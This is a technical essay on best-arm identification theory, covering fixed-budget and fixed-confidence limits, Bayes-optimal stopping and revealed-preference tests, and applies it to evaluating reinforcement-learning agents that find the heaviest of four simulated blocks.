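Qin (2022), in *Open Problem: Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Budget*, asked whether there is a reasonable class of procedures with an exact limit on the error probability for each instance, and a single procedure in the class that attains this limit on every instance. Qin noted that the answer is yes for two Gaussian arms with known noise, where Robbins's rule is optimal and doesn't require knowing the means. Qin also asked whether any other procedure does at least as well on every instance as dividing the samples equally among the arms.

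Degenne called such a limit a complexity, and showed that if one exists it must be the static oracle's. A procedure is allowed to use the shares that suit one particular instance every time, even if it does poorly on others. A limit that holds for all procedures must allow for this one, so it cannot be stricter than the oracle's rate. Degenne then proved that no procedure matches the oracle on every instance when there are two arms with success-or-failure readings, or more than about 380 billion Gaussian arms.

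*Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification* (Goldberger, 2026) closed the gap with a proof for three or more arms. The proof covers Gaussian and success-or-failure readings, as well as the other standard one-parameter families.

### Instances that demand incompatible shares

For four objects with Gaussian noise, the proof starts from a baseline in which objects 1 and 2 are close together, object 3 is far lighter and object 4 is far lighter still. On this baseline the procedure divides its samples in some proportions w₁ to w₄. Three other instances each have a different heaviest object from the baseline:

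| True instance | Oracle's shares | Procedure's rate as a fraction of the oracle's |
|---|---|---|
| Object 2 well above object 1 | 50% each to objects 1 and 2 | w₁ + w₂ |
| Object 3 far above all the others | 41% to object 3, 29% each to objects 1 and 2 | 5.83 × w₃ |
| Object 4 far above all the others | 37% to object 4, 21% each to the rest | 7.46 × w₄ |

Suppose that object 3 is the heaviest but its readings all come out so low that the data look like the baseline. The procedure then divides the samples as it does on the baseline and wrongly names object 1. This is more likely when the procedure takes fewer readings of object 3, so the error rate depends only on w₃, the share of samples given to object 3. The oracle, which knows that objects 1 and 2 are equally distant challengers, achieves 1/(1 + √2)², or about 1/5.83, of the rate that the procedure would reach by giving every sample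 to object 3. With three equal challengers, the fraction is 1/(1 + √3)², or about 1/7.46.

The procedure has to choose its baseline shares without knowing which of the three instances is true. To match the oracle on the first, it would have to give objects 1 and 2 all its samples, which leaves none to detect that object 3 or 4 is the heaviest. The best compromise makes the three fractions equal. It gives 76.6% of the samples to objects 1 and 2 together, 13.1% to object 3 and 10.3% to object 4, and reaches 76.6% of the oracle's rate on each instance. Every other division does worse on at least one of them. The shortfall factor is therefore at least

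1 + 1/5.83 + 1/7.46 = 1 + 0.172 + 0.134 = 1.31

on some instance. To reach the same very small error there, the procedure needs about 31% more samples than the oracle. The factor is at least 1.17 for three arms and 1.80 for ten, and it always exceeds 1 + (log K)/8.

These figures hold in the limit as the budget grows and the distances in the baseline become more and more unequal. The masses need not be extreme, because shrinking all the distances by the same factor does not change the comparison. For four objects with equal Gaussian noise, equal division is worse than the oracle by at most a factor of 2, so the best achievable worst-case factor is between 1.31 and 2.

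### Turning a fixed-confidence procedure into a fixed-budget one

Balagopalan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They convert any good fixed-confidence procedure into a fixed-budget one that needs the same number of samples up to logarithmic factors. The conversion would be easy if the experimenter knew how many samples the procedure takes at each δ. They could choose the δ that matches the budget, run the procedure and name any object if the budget ran out, with a total error probability of at most 2δ.

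That number depends on the unknown gaps, so the experimenter tries a range of error levels, starting with the strictest:

1. Divide the budget into R equal parts, where R is about log₂(T/K).
2. Run the fixed-confidence procedure on the first part with an extremely small δ.
3. If it stops by itself, name its answer and finish.
4. Otherwise discard the run and start again on the next part with the square root of the previous δ.

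Suppose the experimenter has 256 samples for the running example, uses Track-and-Stop with its practical threshold, and ends the range at δ = 1/2. The method splits the samples into six runs of 42, with δ equal to 2⁻³², 2⁻¹⁶, 2⁻⁸, 2⁻⁴, 2⁻² and 2⁻¹. If the averages equalled the true masses, the first three runs would use up their samples without stopping, and the fourth, at δ = 6%, would stop after about 39. The answer would depend on only those 39 samples, although dividing all 256 equally among the objects would give an error probability below one in ten million. The method is more useful in structured problems, such as those in which the means depend on known features of the arms, where it improved on the best earlier fixed-budget guarantees.

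The two results are compatible because they concern different quantities. The exponent in the reduction's guarantee is proportional to T/log T, so the guaranteed exponent per sample shrinks as the budget grows. Goldberger compares exact exponential rates, where losing a logarithmic factor, or even 31%, decides the comparison. Balagopalan and colleagues say they do not claim that any fixed-budget procedure has the best rate on every instance. Their theorem rules out a large difference between the settings, such as a fixed budget requiring the square of the number of samples, but allows the log K factor that Carpentier and Locatelli found.

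### Judging an agent on a fixed budget

No procedure can match the static oracle's accuracy curve on every set of objects, so an evaluator who gives an agent 32 weighings per episode cannot expect the agent to do so. An agent that needs 31% more samples than the oracle on one instance may be as good overall as any procedure can be. Another agent may match the oracle on the running example only because it follows a rule that suits that example, such as ignoring any object whose first reading is low, and do badly when the heaviest object's first reading is low by chance.

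Comparing whole procedures avoids this difficulty. One procedure dominates another if its error rate is at least as good on every instance and better on some. Goldberger reports that Imbens, Qin and Wager built an elimination method in 2025 that dominates equal division for three or more arms with equal Gaussian noise, which answers Qin's second question for that case. With such noise, an agent that always divides its weighings equally among four objects could therefore do better for some masses without doing worse for any. But no procedure dominates equal division when there are two arms and each reading is a success or a failure.

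An evaluator can also score the agent by its worst or average result over many instances. Kato (2025), in *Minimax and Bayes Optimal Best-Arm Identification*, proves that for simple regret a single procedure is optimal by both standards as the budget grows, including the constants. The experimenter weighs all the objects equally often in a pilot phase, drops the clearly light ones, and divides the remaining samples according to the estimated noise. The worst-case regret shrinks like 1/√T, because for any T some instance has a gap of about that size, which T samples cannot reliably detect. The average regret over a smooth prior shrinks like 1/T, because only a fraction of about 1/√T of the instances have gaps that small, and a mistake in one gives a regret of about 1/√T.

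The average depends on the prior, so an evaluator who uses it has to state how the benchmark draws its masses. An agent tested mostly on gaps of 0.5 will look far more accurate than one tested on gaps of 0.1, even if both follow the same procedure. Running Sequential Halving on the same episodes with the same budget gives a baseline that accounts for how hard the drawn masses are to tell apart.

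## Optimal behaviour when each sample is costly

An agent trained by reward usually gains reward for naming the best arm and loses some for naming a wrong one and for each sample it takes. It has neither an error level to guarantee nor a fixed number of samples to use up. The training environment draws each instance from a prior, so the agent meets easy and hard instances in fixed proportions. The Bayes-optimal behaviour earns the most reward on average under that prior, and it determines both the number of samples and the error rate.

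Delay can reduce the agent's reward through a fixed penalty per sample or through a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that multiplies the final reward once for each step before the answer. Denil, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Perform Physics Experiments via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a discount factor in a simulated task where an agent pokes four blocks to find the heaviest. At every step the agent either pokes a block or names one, and a smaller γ encourages it to answer sooner. With γ = 0.95 and a reward of +1 for a correct answer, the discounted reward is 0.86 after three pokes and 0.36 after twenty.

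### The decision to stop

Let h be everything the agent has observed so far, and let pᵢ(h) be the probability, given h, that block i is the heaviest. If a right answer pays +1 and a wrong one −1, naming the most probable block is worth 2 × max pᵢ(h) − 1 on average. The value of the agent's position, V(h), is the better of answering now and poking again:

V(h) = max { 2 maxᵢ pᵢ(h) − 1, γ × maxᵢ E[V(h and the next reading of block i)] }

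The first term is the value of answering immediately. The second is the discounted value of poking the most useful block and behaving optimally from then on, averaged over the readings the agent expects given the prior and the data. The agent should stop when the first term is at least as large as the second. If each sample subtracts a fixed amount c from the reward instead of discounting it, the second term becomes maxᵢ E[V] − c. *Suboptimal Performance of the Bayes Optimal Algorithm in Frequentist Best Arm Identification* (2022) gives the corresponding recursion for a fixed budget, where the agent cannot stop early and only the final choice matters.

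If the task has a time limit, the agent can in principle solve the recursion backwards from the last step, which is practical for very small problems. *Beyond Binomial and Negative Binomial* (2018) does this for estimating a single unknown success rate with a Beta prior, comparing the cost of stopping with the cost of one more trial at every possible pair of counts. With up to 100 trials, there are only 5,151 pairs. Four such arms need eight counts, which have about 350 billion possible combinations over the same number of trials. With Gaussian readings, the averages can take any value, so no finite table covers them all. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2020), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that planning over an agent's beliefs is PSPACE-hard, so computer scientists expect no fast method for the general problem. Researchers therefore rely on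 approximations, including stopping rules that neural networks learn from simulated experiments.

An agent that looks only one sample ahead can stop too early. Suppose two arms have had equal numbers of trials and one is ahead by two successes. One more trial cannot change which arm looks better, so it has no value by itself, but five more trials together might change that.

The recursion has a simple solution when the agent must choose between two fully specified hypotheses, because a single probability then summarizes all the data. If there is a penalty for each observation and for mistakes, the Bayes-optimal procedure is Wald's sequential test, which stops when the probability of either hypothesis is high enough. Harding and Kandasamy (2025), in *Balancing Performance and Costs in Best Arm Identification*, trace this result to Arrow and colleagues and to Wald and Wolfowitz. Finding the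 exact thresholds still requires solving complicated equations.

### A worked case with four blocks

The recursion is also easy to solve if one poke reveals a block's mass exactly. In the task by Denil and colleagues, the environment picks one of four blocks at random to be the "heavy" one and draws its mass from a Beta(β, 1) distribution, which makes masses near 1 more likely. It draws the other three masses from Beta(1, β), which makes masses near 0 more likely. The heavy block's mass is below x with probability x^β, and a light block's mass is above x with probability (1 − x)^β. A larger β makes the task easier because it separates the heavy block's mass further from the others.

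If the first poke reveals a mass of x, the odds that the poked block is the heavy one are x^(β−1) to 3(1 − x)^(β−1), since there are three light blocks. The agent also has to allow for the small chance that a light block outweighs the heavy one.

With β = 10 and x = 0.9, the odds are 0.39 to 0.000000003, and the block is not the heaviest about 5 times in a billion. Answering now is worth almost exactly 1. Any plan with another poke is worth at most 0.95, so the agent should answer at once.

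With β = 3 and x = 0.75, the odds are 0.5625 to 0.1875, or 3 to 1. If this is the heavy block, all three light blocks are below 0.75 with probability 0.954. If it is a light block, it can still be the heaviest, with probability 0.409. The overall probability is

0.75 × 0.954 + 0.25 × 0.409 = 0.818,

which makes an immediate answer worth 0.64. Poking the other three blocks guarantees a correct answer and is worth 0.95³ = 0.86, so the agent should continue.

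Answering at once beats this plan when the first mass is above about 0.821. But the agent can do slightly better than poke all three by poking one more block and then naming the heavier of the two. If the first block is the heaviest with probability P, the other three share the remaining probability equally, so one more poke raises the chance of a correct answer to P + (1 − P)/3. Answering at once is then better when P is above 0.932, which raises the threshold to a mass of about 0.824.

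The next table gives this switch for the three values of β that Denil and colleagues used, with γ = 0.95. It also shows how often the first poke is enough and how often the two heaviest blocks are nearly tied.

| β | Answer at once if the first mass exceeds | Episodes answered after one poke | Episodes with a mass gap below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.82 | 11% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 21% | 0.2% |
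| 10 | 0.60 | 25% | 0.0006% |

At β = 10 an optimal agent almost always stops as soon as it finds the heavy block. If the first three blocks are light, it should name the fourth without touching it. This strategy takes about 2.25 pokes on average.

### Noisy readings at a fixed price

With noisy readings, the agent also has to decide how carefully to compare the blocks. Harding and Kandasamy define the cost of an experiment as the probability of a wrong answer plus c times the number of samples, so c is the price of a sample when a mistake costs 1. Take two objects, readings with a standard deviation of 0.2, and c = 0.01. Suppose that the experimenter knows the gap but not which object is heavier, and decides in advance how often to weigh each one. The best choices are:

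| Gap | Weighings of each object | Chance of a mistake | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 2% | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 6% | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 19% | 0.31 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 38% | 0.44 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 47% | 0.49 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 50% | 0.50 |

The optimal number of weighings rises as the gap Δ shrinks, then falls to zero. When the gap is 0.01, a pair of weighings costs 0.02 and lowers the chance of a mistake by only 0.014, so the experimenter should guess. Harding and Kandasamy proved that when the gap is at least √(σ²c), which is 0.02 here, the worst-case cost of any procedure is at least of order σ²c/Δ², times a logarithm. Below that gap, the lower bound is a constant 1/4. If the penalty is the difference in mass between the best object and the chosen one, guessing becomes worthwhile at larger gaps, of order (σ²c)^(1/3), or about 0.07, because the penalty for confusing similar objects is small.

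An experimenter can do better by deciding when to stop based on the readings. If the gap is 0.2, Wald's test should stop when the odds reach roughly 40 to 1. It then takes about 7 weighings in total and makes a mistake about 2% of the time, which reduces the cost from 0.16 to about 0.1.

Harding and Kandasamy also designed DBCARE, a procedure for experimenters who don't know the gap. It works like successive elimination but limits the number of rounds. For two objects the limit is 1/(2ec), where e ≈ 2.718, so with c = 0.01 the experimenter weighs each object at most 18 times and then names the one with the higher average. The limit is the largest number of weighings that their reference policy, which is given the gap, would use for any gap. The resulting cost matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

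Discounting and a fixed penalty per sample lead to different behaviour on near-ties. With discounting, each further sample reduces the value of the current answer by a fraction, so with γ = 0.95 an answer worth 0.9 loses 0.045. When two blocks are equally likely to be the heaviest, sampling again loses no expected reward, because a guess that earns either +1 or −1 is worth zero on average. A completely undecided agent should therefore keep sampling under discounting, but may do better to guess under a fixed penalty. As it becomes clear that the gap is tiny, the discounted agent should accept weaker evidence, since further samples improve the answer too slowly.

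Discounting also reduces later penalties. Guessing among four blocks before any poke has an expected reward of −0.5. Denil and colleagues ended episodes with a negative reward after 100 steps, and a penalty of −1 at that point is discounted to −0.006 at γ = 0.95. An agent that has not learned to interpret the blocks would therefore do better to wait for the time limit than to guess.

### Why certainty is too expensive on average

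A δ-correct procedure must resolve even near-ties, which takes a manageable number of samples on any single instance but not on average over a prior that allows gaps close to zero. Jang, Komiyama and Yamazaki (2024) proved in *Fixed Confidence Best Arm Identification in the Bayesian Setting* that if the means come from a Gaussian prior, every δ-correct procedure needs an infinite number of samples on average.

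In the proof, the probability that the gap is below a small number g is roughly proportional to g, while the number of samples needed to resolve a gap of size g grows like 1/g². The contribution of near-ties to the average number of samples therefore grows like 1/g, without limit, as g shrinks.

The block task has the same problem if its pokes are noisy. With β = 3, the probability density of the gap Δ near zero is about 1.42. With noise of 0.2 and δ = 5%, any δ-correct procedure needs at least 0.85/Δ² samples. Gaps between 0.01 and 0.1 add about 110 samples to the average over all episodes. Including gaps down to 0.001 raises this to about 1,200, and down to 0.0001 to about 12,000.

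Jang and colleagues replace the guarantee on every instance with a weaker one, that the average error over the prior is at most δ. The experimenter can then guess on the instances with the smallest gaps and save samples for the others. With β = 3, guessing between the top two blocks whenever the gap is below 0.07 would give an average error of about 5%. For an average error of 0.5%, the experimenter could guess only when the gap is below 0.007. The hardest remaining instances would then need a hundred times as many samples but be ten times rarer, so the average number of samples would grow about tenfold, roughly in proportion to 1/δ. On a single instance, the same reduction in error only about doubles the lower bound on the number of samples.

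Jang and colleagues proved that no procedure can do better than order L²/δ, where L is the density of the gap at zero. They came within a logarithmic factor of this with successive elimination and an early stop. When the confidence intervals show that the remaining arms differ by at most δ/(4L), the experimenter picks one of them at random. They tested the method on 1,000 random pairs of arms with δ = 10%:

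| Procedure | Average samples | Longest run | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination with early stopping | 10,600 | 235,000 | 1.5% |
| Top-two Thompson sampling | 156,000 | 109 million | 0.5% |
| TTUCB | 195,000 | 113 million | 0% |

The two top-two methods made fewer errors than the new procedure, but all three had error rates far below the permitted 10%. The extra samples came from the longest runs, since a single run of 109 million samples adds 109,000 to an average over 1,000 runs.

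*Bayesian Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification with Abstention* (Huang, Hou and Tan, 2026) removed the remaining logarithmic factor for Gaussian priors and readings, so the best possible average number of samples is of order 1/δ. The paper also lets the experimenter decline to answer with probability at most α. Its procedure, Screen-and-Confirm, first samples all the arms equally in stages, each able to detect a gap half as large as the last. When one arm is clearly ahead, the experimenter estimates how hard the instance is. If it is not too hard, the experimenter confirms the answer with a fresh batch of samples, divided among the arms in the best proportions for the estimated gaps. Otherwise the experimenter usually abstains.

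Without abstention, cutting δ from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ multiplies the average number of samples by about 100. If the experimenter may abstain 1% of the time, the formula for the growth rate increases by a factor of only about 2.6. This smaller increase depends on being able to choose which instances to leave unanswered. If the chance of abstaining must be at most α on every instance, abstention only reduces the number of samples to 1 − α times what it would otherwise be.

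An agent in the block task cannot abstain, but it can answer a hard instance early and accept a high risk of error. An optimal agent will therefore make some mistakes, and most of them should occur when the two heaviest blocks are nearly tied.

### Testable predictions

The exact optimum is rarely known for noisy tasks, but the theory predicts how behaviour should change with the prior, the instance and the penalty for delay.

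1. The agent should sample every arm before answering unless the prior makes this unnecessary. In the exact version of the block task with γ = 0.95, an optimal agent answers after one poke in 25% of episodes at β = 10, but in only 11% at β = 3. An agent that always pokes all four blocks has not adapted to the prior.
2. The agent should sample for longer when the two best arms are close. This applies to noisy readings, because an exact reading reveals even a tiny gap at once. Under a price per sample, the trend should reverse at very small gaps if the agent can tell that the gap is too small to be worth resolving.
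3. After a first look at every arm, the agent should concentrate on the top two, unless others are nearly as good as the second. In the running example, Garivier and Kaufmann's lower bound implies a share of 94% for the top two objects.
4. The agent should sample more when delay is cheap. Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 at β = 3 increases the value of poking three more blocks from 0.86 to 0.97. The first mass then has to be almost 0.9 before an immediate answer is best, and the share of episodes answered after one poke falls from 11% to 7%.

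Qin and Russo further support the third prediction. They study experiments with general costs per period, after which the experimenter applies the chosen option to a large population. As the population becomes very large, the costs affect how often the experimenter should sample the best arm, but not how to divide the remaining samples among the other arms, which still follows the rule of equal evidence. Qin and Russo caution that this theory does not apply when sampling costs are high or the differences are almost undetectable, since it may then be better to choose a slightly worse option quickly. In the block task with γ = 0.95, an agent may take only a few pokes, so the first prediction is likely to matter more than the third.

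These predictions describe an agent that knows the prior and how noisy the readings are. Denil and colleagues tested several of these patterns on trained agents, and point out that their agents started without knowing that the task contained a bandit problem. Such an agent has to learn from its rewards how masses vary between episodes and what a poke reveals.

### Inferring the costs from behaviour

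An evaluator can also start from an agent's observed behaviour and ask whether any costs would make it optimal. Economists use similar revealed-preference tests to check whether a shopper's purchases are consistent with some stable set of preferences. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy apply the idea to agents that decide when to stop collecting data.

The analyst observes the agent in at least two settings that differ in the costs of mistakes but not in the cost or quality of the readings. For each setting the analyst records which block was heaviest in each trial, the agent's answers and, in the version for sequential testing, the average number of samples. The behaviour must then pass two checks. First, changing the agent's answer within a setting must not lower the expected cost. For example, the agent fails if all mistakes are equally bad and block 3 is most often the heaviest when it names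 block 2. Second, replacing the agent's behaviour in one setting with its behaviour from another must not lower the expected cost there.

For the second check, let eₘ be the error rate in setting m, Cₘ the average number of pokes, and Lₘ the unknown cost of a mistake, measured in pokes. The condition for every pair of settings m and n is

Lₘeₘ + Cₘ ≤ Lₘeₙ + Cₙ.

Suppose an agent errs 10% of the time with 4 pokes in setting A, and 2% of the time with 8 pokes in setting B. Let L_A and L_B be the loss from a mistake in each setting, measured in pokes. The condition for A gives 0.08 L_A ≤ 4, so L_A is at most 50. The condition for B gives 0.08 L_B ≥ 4, so L_B is at least 50. The agent passes because positive losses can satisfy both conditions. If it had erred 12% of the time with 8 pokes in B, no positive loss could explain its behaviour, since behaving as it did in A would have led to fewer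 errors with half the pokes.

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy prove that the two checks are necessary and sufficient for optimality relative to the strategies the analyst has observed. In a simulation with three settings and 100,000 trials, the true costs fell inside the range the test allowed. In another, with 100 settings and ten million trials, their method for choosing a single estimate recovered the costs with an error of about 4%. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, explains that a more general version of the test doesn't need the stopping times. The analyst can treat all the readings up to the stop as one large observation and use only the truth and the answers.

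Passing the test is weak evidence of good behaviour, however. The test compares the agent only with itself in other settings, so it misses consistent waste. If the agent in the example took 8 pokes in A and 16 in B for the same error rates, it would still pass, with 100 pokes as the dividing line instead of 50. The test also yields a range of possible costs that fit the data equally well. With only one setting, any behaviour passes. Krishnamurthy adds that constant rewards and free information satisfy the inequalities trivially, so the analyst should require the inequalities to hold by some positive margin.

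The version of the test that uses average stopping times assumes a fixed cost per sample and an agent that controls only when to stop. In the block task, an agent that also chooses which block to poke needs the more general test, which is easier to pass because it allows almost any cost of information. If rewards are discounted, the average number of pokes is not enough, because the value of an answer depends on exactly when the agent gives it.

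An evaluator who sets the rewards can avoid some of this by calculating the discounted reward directly. When rewards are discounted at γ = 0.95, an agent trained at 0.95 should earn at least as much as one trained at 0.99, and the reverse should hold at γ = 0.99. But if one agent learned to interpret the blocks less well, the comparison could fail even though both agents stop at the best moment given what they can perceive.

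## Agents trained to find the heaviest block

At the 2017 International Conference on Learning Representations, Denil and colleagues presented neural networks that had learned to find the heaviest of four simulated blocks by poking them. The researchers used the theory of best arm identification to predict how a good experimenter would behave, then checked whether the trained networks behaved that way. Agents trained with deep reinforcement learning had already beaten people at Go and Atari video games, but it was unclear whether the method could produce agents that discover a property no image shows. The idea came from research on infants, who push, throw and bite objects and seem to learn from what happens.

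### The block task

The four blocks are the same size, stand in a line and can move only up and down. For each episode, the simulator draws new masses that are unrelated to the blocks' colours or positions. An agent that only looks at the blocks has to guess, and is right a quarter of the time.

At every step the agent picks one of eight actions. Four apply a vertical force of fixed size to the centre of one block. The other four name a block as the heaviest and end the episode. The agent gets a negative reward if it answers wrongly or fails to answer within 100 steps. Denil and colleagues let the agent push the blocks directly because they did not want to study the separate, hard problem of controlling a robot arm.

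The average mass gap rises with β, from 0.36 at β = 3 to 0.55 at β = 5 and 0.75 at β = 10. Denil and colleagues compared agents trained at different values of β to see how the mix of episodes affects an agent's strategy. They also compared the episodes of a single trained agent to see how it responds to the mass gap in each one.

### A hidden bandit problem

The bandit problem in this task is hidden because the agent receives no readings of mass. At every step it sees either the heights of the four blocks or an 84-by-84-pixel image. It has to learn from rewards alone that blocks respond differently to the same push, and that these responses are related to the right answer.

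A procedure such as successive elimination needs a number from every pull. To run one here, the designer would have to specify how a block's movement depends on its mass or have the algorithm learn that relation. Either choice would build in the knowledge that the task contains a bandit problem. Denil and colleagues wanted their agents to start without that knowledge, so they ran no bandit algorithms on the task and used the theory only to interpret the results.

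This is a good reason not to enter a bandit algorithm as a competitor, but an evaluator can still use one as a reference, because the evaluator has the simulator and can work out the mass from the movement. The agent can also learn the prior and the effect of a push during training, so an optimal agent that knows both would have been a fair comparison.

The task also differs from the standard bandit model because the difficulty of comparing two blocks depends on how heavy they are, as well as on the gap between their masses. A push of force F gives a block of mass m an acceleration of F/m, less gravity, so the difference between two blocks' accelerations is proportional to the difference between their values of 1/m. That difference is 6.7 for masses of 0.1 and 0.3, but only 0.32 for masses of 0.7 and 0.9, which are also 0.2 apart. These figures assume that the simulator multiplies all the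 masses by the same constant to suit the strength of the push. If so, the accelerations of the heavy pair differ by about one-twentieth as much as those of the light pair, which makes the heavy pair harder to tell apart, and the agent usually has to compare heavy blocks.

The agent also sees all four blocks at every step. If one block is still moving while the agent pokes another, the next observation gives information about both, whereas a bandit sample gives information about only one arm. A second poke of a block that is still moving starts from a different height and speed, so it is not an independent measurement of the same quantity. The number of steps in an episode is therefore only a rough count of samples.

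### The network and its training

The agent is a recurrent network with 100 long short-term memory (LSTM) units. At each step, the network combines the new observation with an internal state carried over from the previous step, so the state can hold what earlier pokes in the episode revealed. The connection weights change only during training and store what stays the same across episodes, such as how a light block moves. When the agent receives pictures instead of heights, three layers of image filters process each picture first.

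Denil and colleagues trained the network with asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), in which several copies of the agent play at the same time. The network outputs a probability for each action and a prediction of the discounted reward still to come. If an episode turns out better than predicted, training makes the actions in it more likely. Each update covered a whole episode, so the reward for a right answer could make the agent more likely to repeat a poke it had made many steps earlier.

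The single reward at the end trains the sampling, stopping and recommendation rules together. A wrong answer counts against all the actions that led to it, whether the agent poked the wrong blocks, stopped too soon or misread what it had seen. Final accuracy also combines these three kinds of error, which makes the experiments harder to interpret.

### What the agents learned

The first experiment tested whether agents could learn the task. Denil and colleagues trained agents at β = 3, 5 and 10, using either heights or pictures as observations, and plotted the best half of ten random seeds for each setting. Agents learned about equally well from both. Accuracy levelled off below 100%, and did so at a lower level in harder settings. Because the plots leave out the worse half of the seeds, they show what training can achieve but not how often it fails.

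Denil and colleagues attribute the lower plateaus to episodes in which the two heaviest blocks are almost tied. But at β = 3, even an agent that guesses whenever the gap is below 0.07 can be right about 95% of the time, so near-ties alone cannot explain a plateau below that. A lower plateau would mean that the agent could not resolve larger gaps, or that it answered early because delay reduces the reward. Answering early for that reason would not be a fault, since an optimal agent does the same. Nobody calculated the optimal accuracy for this task, so the curves cannot show how much of the shortfall was avoidable.

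The second experiment tested whether agents poke less when finding one heavy block is usually enough to identify the heaviest. Denil and colleagues trained three agents at each value of β, with a discount factor of γ = 0.95, and then ran each for 10,000 steps. At β = 10, the agents appeared to search for a single heavy block and answer as soon as they found one, which takes about two pokes on average. At β = 3, they rarely answered before the fourth poke, the earliest they could have touched every block. The calculation for exact readings also predicts fewer pokes at β = 10, and the agents learned this behavior without being told the distribution of masses.

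However, episode length does not show which blocks an agent poked. An episode in which the agent pokes one block four times is as long as one in which it pokes each block once. The theory's most distinctive prediction is that an experimenter should first test all the blocks, then return to the two strongest candidates. Denil and colleagues did not analyse how agents divided their pokes between the blocks, so their results neither support nor contradict this prediction.

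In the third experiment, they raised γ to 0.99, which discounted delayed rewards less and made episodes longer. After training, they ran each agent for 100,000 steps and plotted the length of each episode against its mass gap. The lengths varied widely, but episodes tended to be longer when the gap was small. The plots show individual agents, each with a straight line fitted to its episodes.

Denil and colleagues used a companion task to test whether an agent had learned to stop after a fixed number of steps. The agent knocks over a tower of five blocks, some of them invisibly joined, and says how many separate pieces there are. They trained it with 0.1 seconds between actions, then tested it at shorter intervals, down to 0.01 seconds, for 50 episodes at each setting. An agent that waited for a fixed number of steps would have answered in a tenth of the time at the shortest interval, often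 before the tower had fallen. The trained agent took roughly the same number of seconds over most of the range, which meant about ten times as many actions at the shortest interval. Its accuracy fell slightly from a nearly perfect level. The agent was therefore waiting for something to happen in the scene. They did not run this test on the heaviest-block task.

### What the effect of the mass gap implies

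The third experiment seems to match the theory most clearly, since the theory predicts that a small gap calls for more samples. That prediction holds only if the readings are noisy, because with exact readings four pokes would always be enough. In the second experiment, where waiting reduced the reward more, the great majority of episodes ended within 30 steps, so some lasted far longer than four. The agents must have remained uncertain about blocks they had already poked.

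Denil and colleagues do not say where this uncertainty came from, but the task allows for several sources. The network might estimate a block's mass inaccurately even when it observes the movement accurately. The movement might also vary between pokes because the block starts at a different height and speed each time. Or the network might retain only an imprecise estimate of the first block's mass by the time the agent pokes the fourth.

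The source of an agent's error determines whether more poking helps. If its network always translates the same movement into the same wrong mass, poking again repeats the mistake. If readings vary between pokes, the variation behaves more like ordinary noise, and repetition reduces the error it causes. If the agent forgets earlier readings, poking a block again helps even when every reading is exact, because it replaces the lost reading. All three agents could poke for longer when the masses are close, but only the one with varying readings faces the problem that best arm identification theory describes.

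A later robot experiment shows that an agent's memory can fail even when its sensor readings are clear. In *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026), a small recurrent network trained to imitate an expert controls an arm that lifts an object of one of four masses, between 0.1 and 2.5 kg. The arm sags under the load, and the height of its tool differs by 7.5 to 15 mm between neighbouring masses, while the sensor noise is 2 mm. If the noise is random with a standard deviation of 2 mm, averaging four readings would confuse neighbouring masses about once in 10,000 lifts. However, the network typically stored two neighbouring masses as the same code, so it kept only 1.5 of the 2 bits needed to tell all four apart. The stored information stayed constant after the arm put the object down, so the loss happened when the network first recorded the mass.

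The same experiment showed that the scene can retain information the agent is supposed to remember. In a first version, a separate program could identify an object's mass from the camera-side record 88.5% of the time after the arm had let go, because the arm put heavier objects down in a slightly different place. An evaluator using the block task to test an agent's memory would need to check that the blocks' heights don't reveal earlier results in a similar way.

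Gap and episode length would be correlated even if every poke gave an exact reading. With exact pokes, β = 3 and γ = 0.99, an optimal agent answers after one poke only when it finds a block with a mass of almost 0.9 or more. The average gap in those episodes is about 0.53, compared with 0.36 over all episodes, because a block that heavy tends to be much heavier than the others. A straight line fitted to all the episodes would therefore slope downwards even for this agent. Looking only at episodes in which the agent had already poked every block would remove this effect.

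The straight line also does not show the shape of the relationship. With noisy readings and a fixed tolerated error, the number of samples needed grows like 1/Δ² as the gap Δ shrinks. If the error in each reading has a standard deviation of 0.05, one poke of each block puts the two heaviest in the wrong order 24% of the time at a gap of 0.05, but only 0.2% of the time at a gap of 0.2. An efficient agent should therefore take about the same number of pokes at all large gaps and many more at small ones, though discounting should make the increase level off at very small gaps. A straight line does not show whether an agent follows this pattern or has a mild general tendency to hesitate.

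Denil and colleagues claimed only that the agents' behaviour was qualitatively right, and their evidence supports this. It doesn't show that the agents took even roughly the right number of samples for the gap.

### Learned pokes against random ones

The last experiment on the block task tested whether the agents had learned to choose informative pokes. Denil and colleagues replaced the pokes of trained agents with random ones, and the agents became less accurate. This shows that the choice of pokes mattered, but random poking is a weak baseline. Four random pokes reach all four blocks only 9% of the time and miss the heaviest block 32% of the time. Even after eight random pokes, the heaviest block remains untouched in 10% of episodes. An agent that poked the blocks in order from left to right would do much better than random poking, without learning which blocks deserve more attention.

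The random pokes may also have reduced accuracy because they were unfamiliar. The network was trained on sequences produced by its own choices of pokes, and random pokes may produce sequences that were rare or absent in training, such as three pokes of the same light block in a row. The network might then process evidence incorrectly even when it would be clear to another observer, or stop at the wrong time. Some of the lost accuracy would then come from unfamiliarity, although all of it is attributed to the pokes in the experiment.

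Two further controls would separate these causes. The evaluator could train a new agent in an environment that picks the pokes at random, so that the agent learns to interpret random pokes and only has to decide when to answer. Comparing its performance with the original agent's would measure the value of choosing pokes. The evaluator could also train an agent to answer after poking the blocks in a fixed order. Comparing that agent with the original would show whether the original's choices do more than cover every block.

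### An agent rewarded for information

In *Active physical inference via reinforcement learning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2019) dropped the requirement that the agent give an answer and rewarded it directly for the information its actions revealed. Their simulated world holds four pucks on a flat surface, with masses between 1 and 3 kg. Each pair of pucks may attract or repel each other. The agent can grab a puck and drag it along one of 31 path shapes, some smooth and some jerky. Combined with the choice of puck and direction, these shapes give 645 possible actions.

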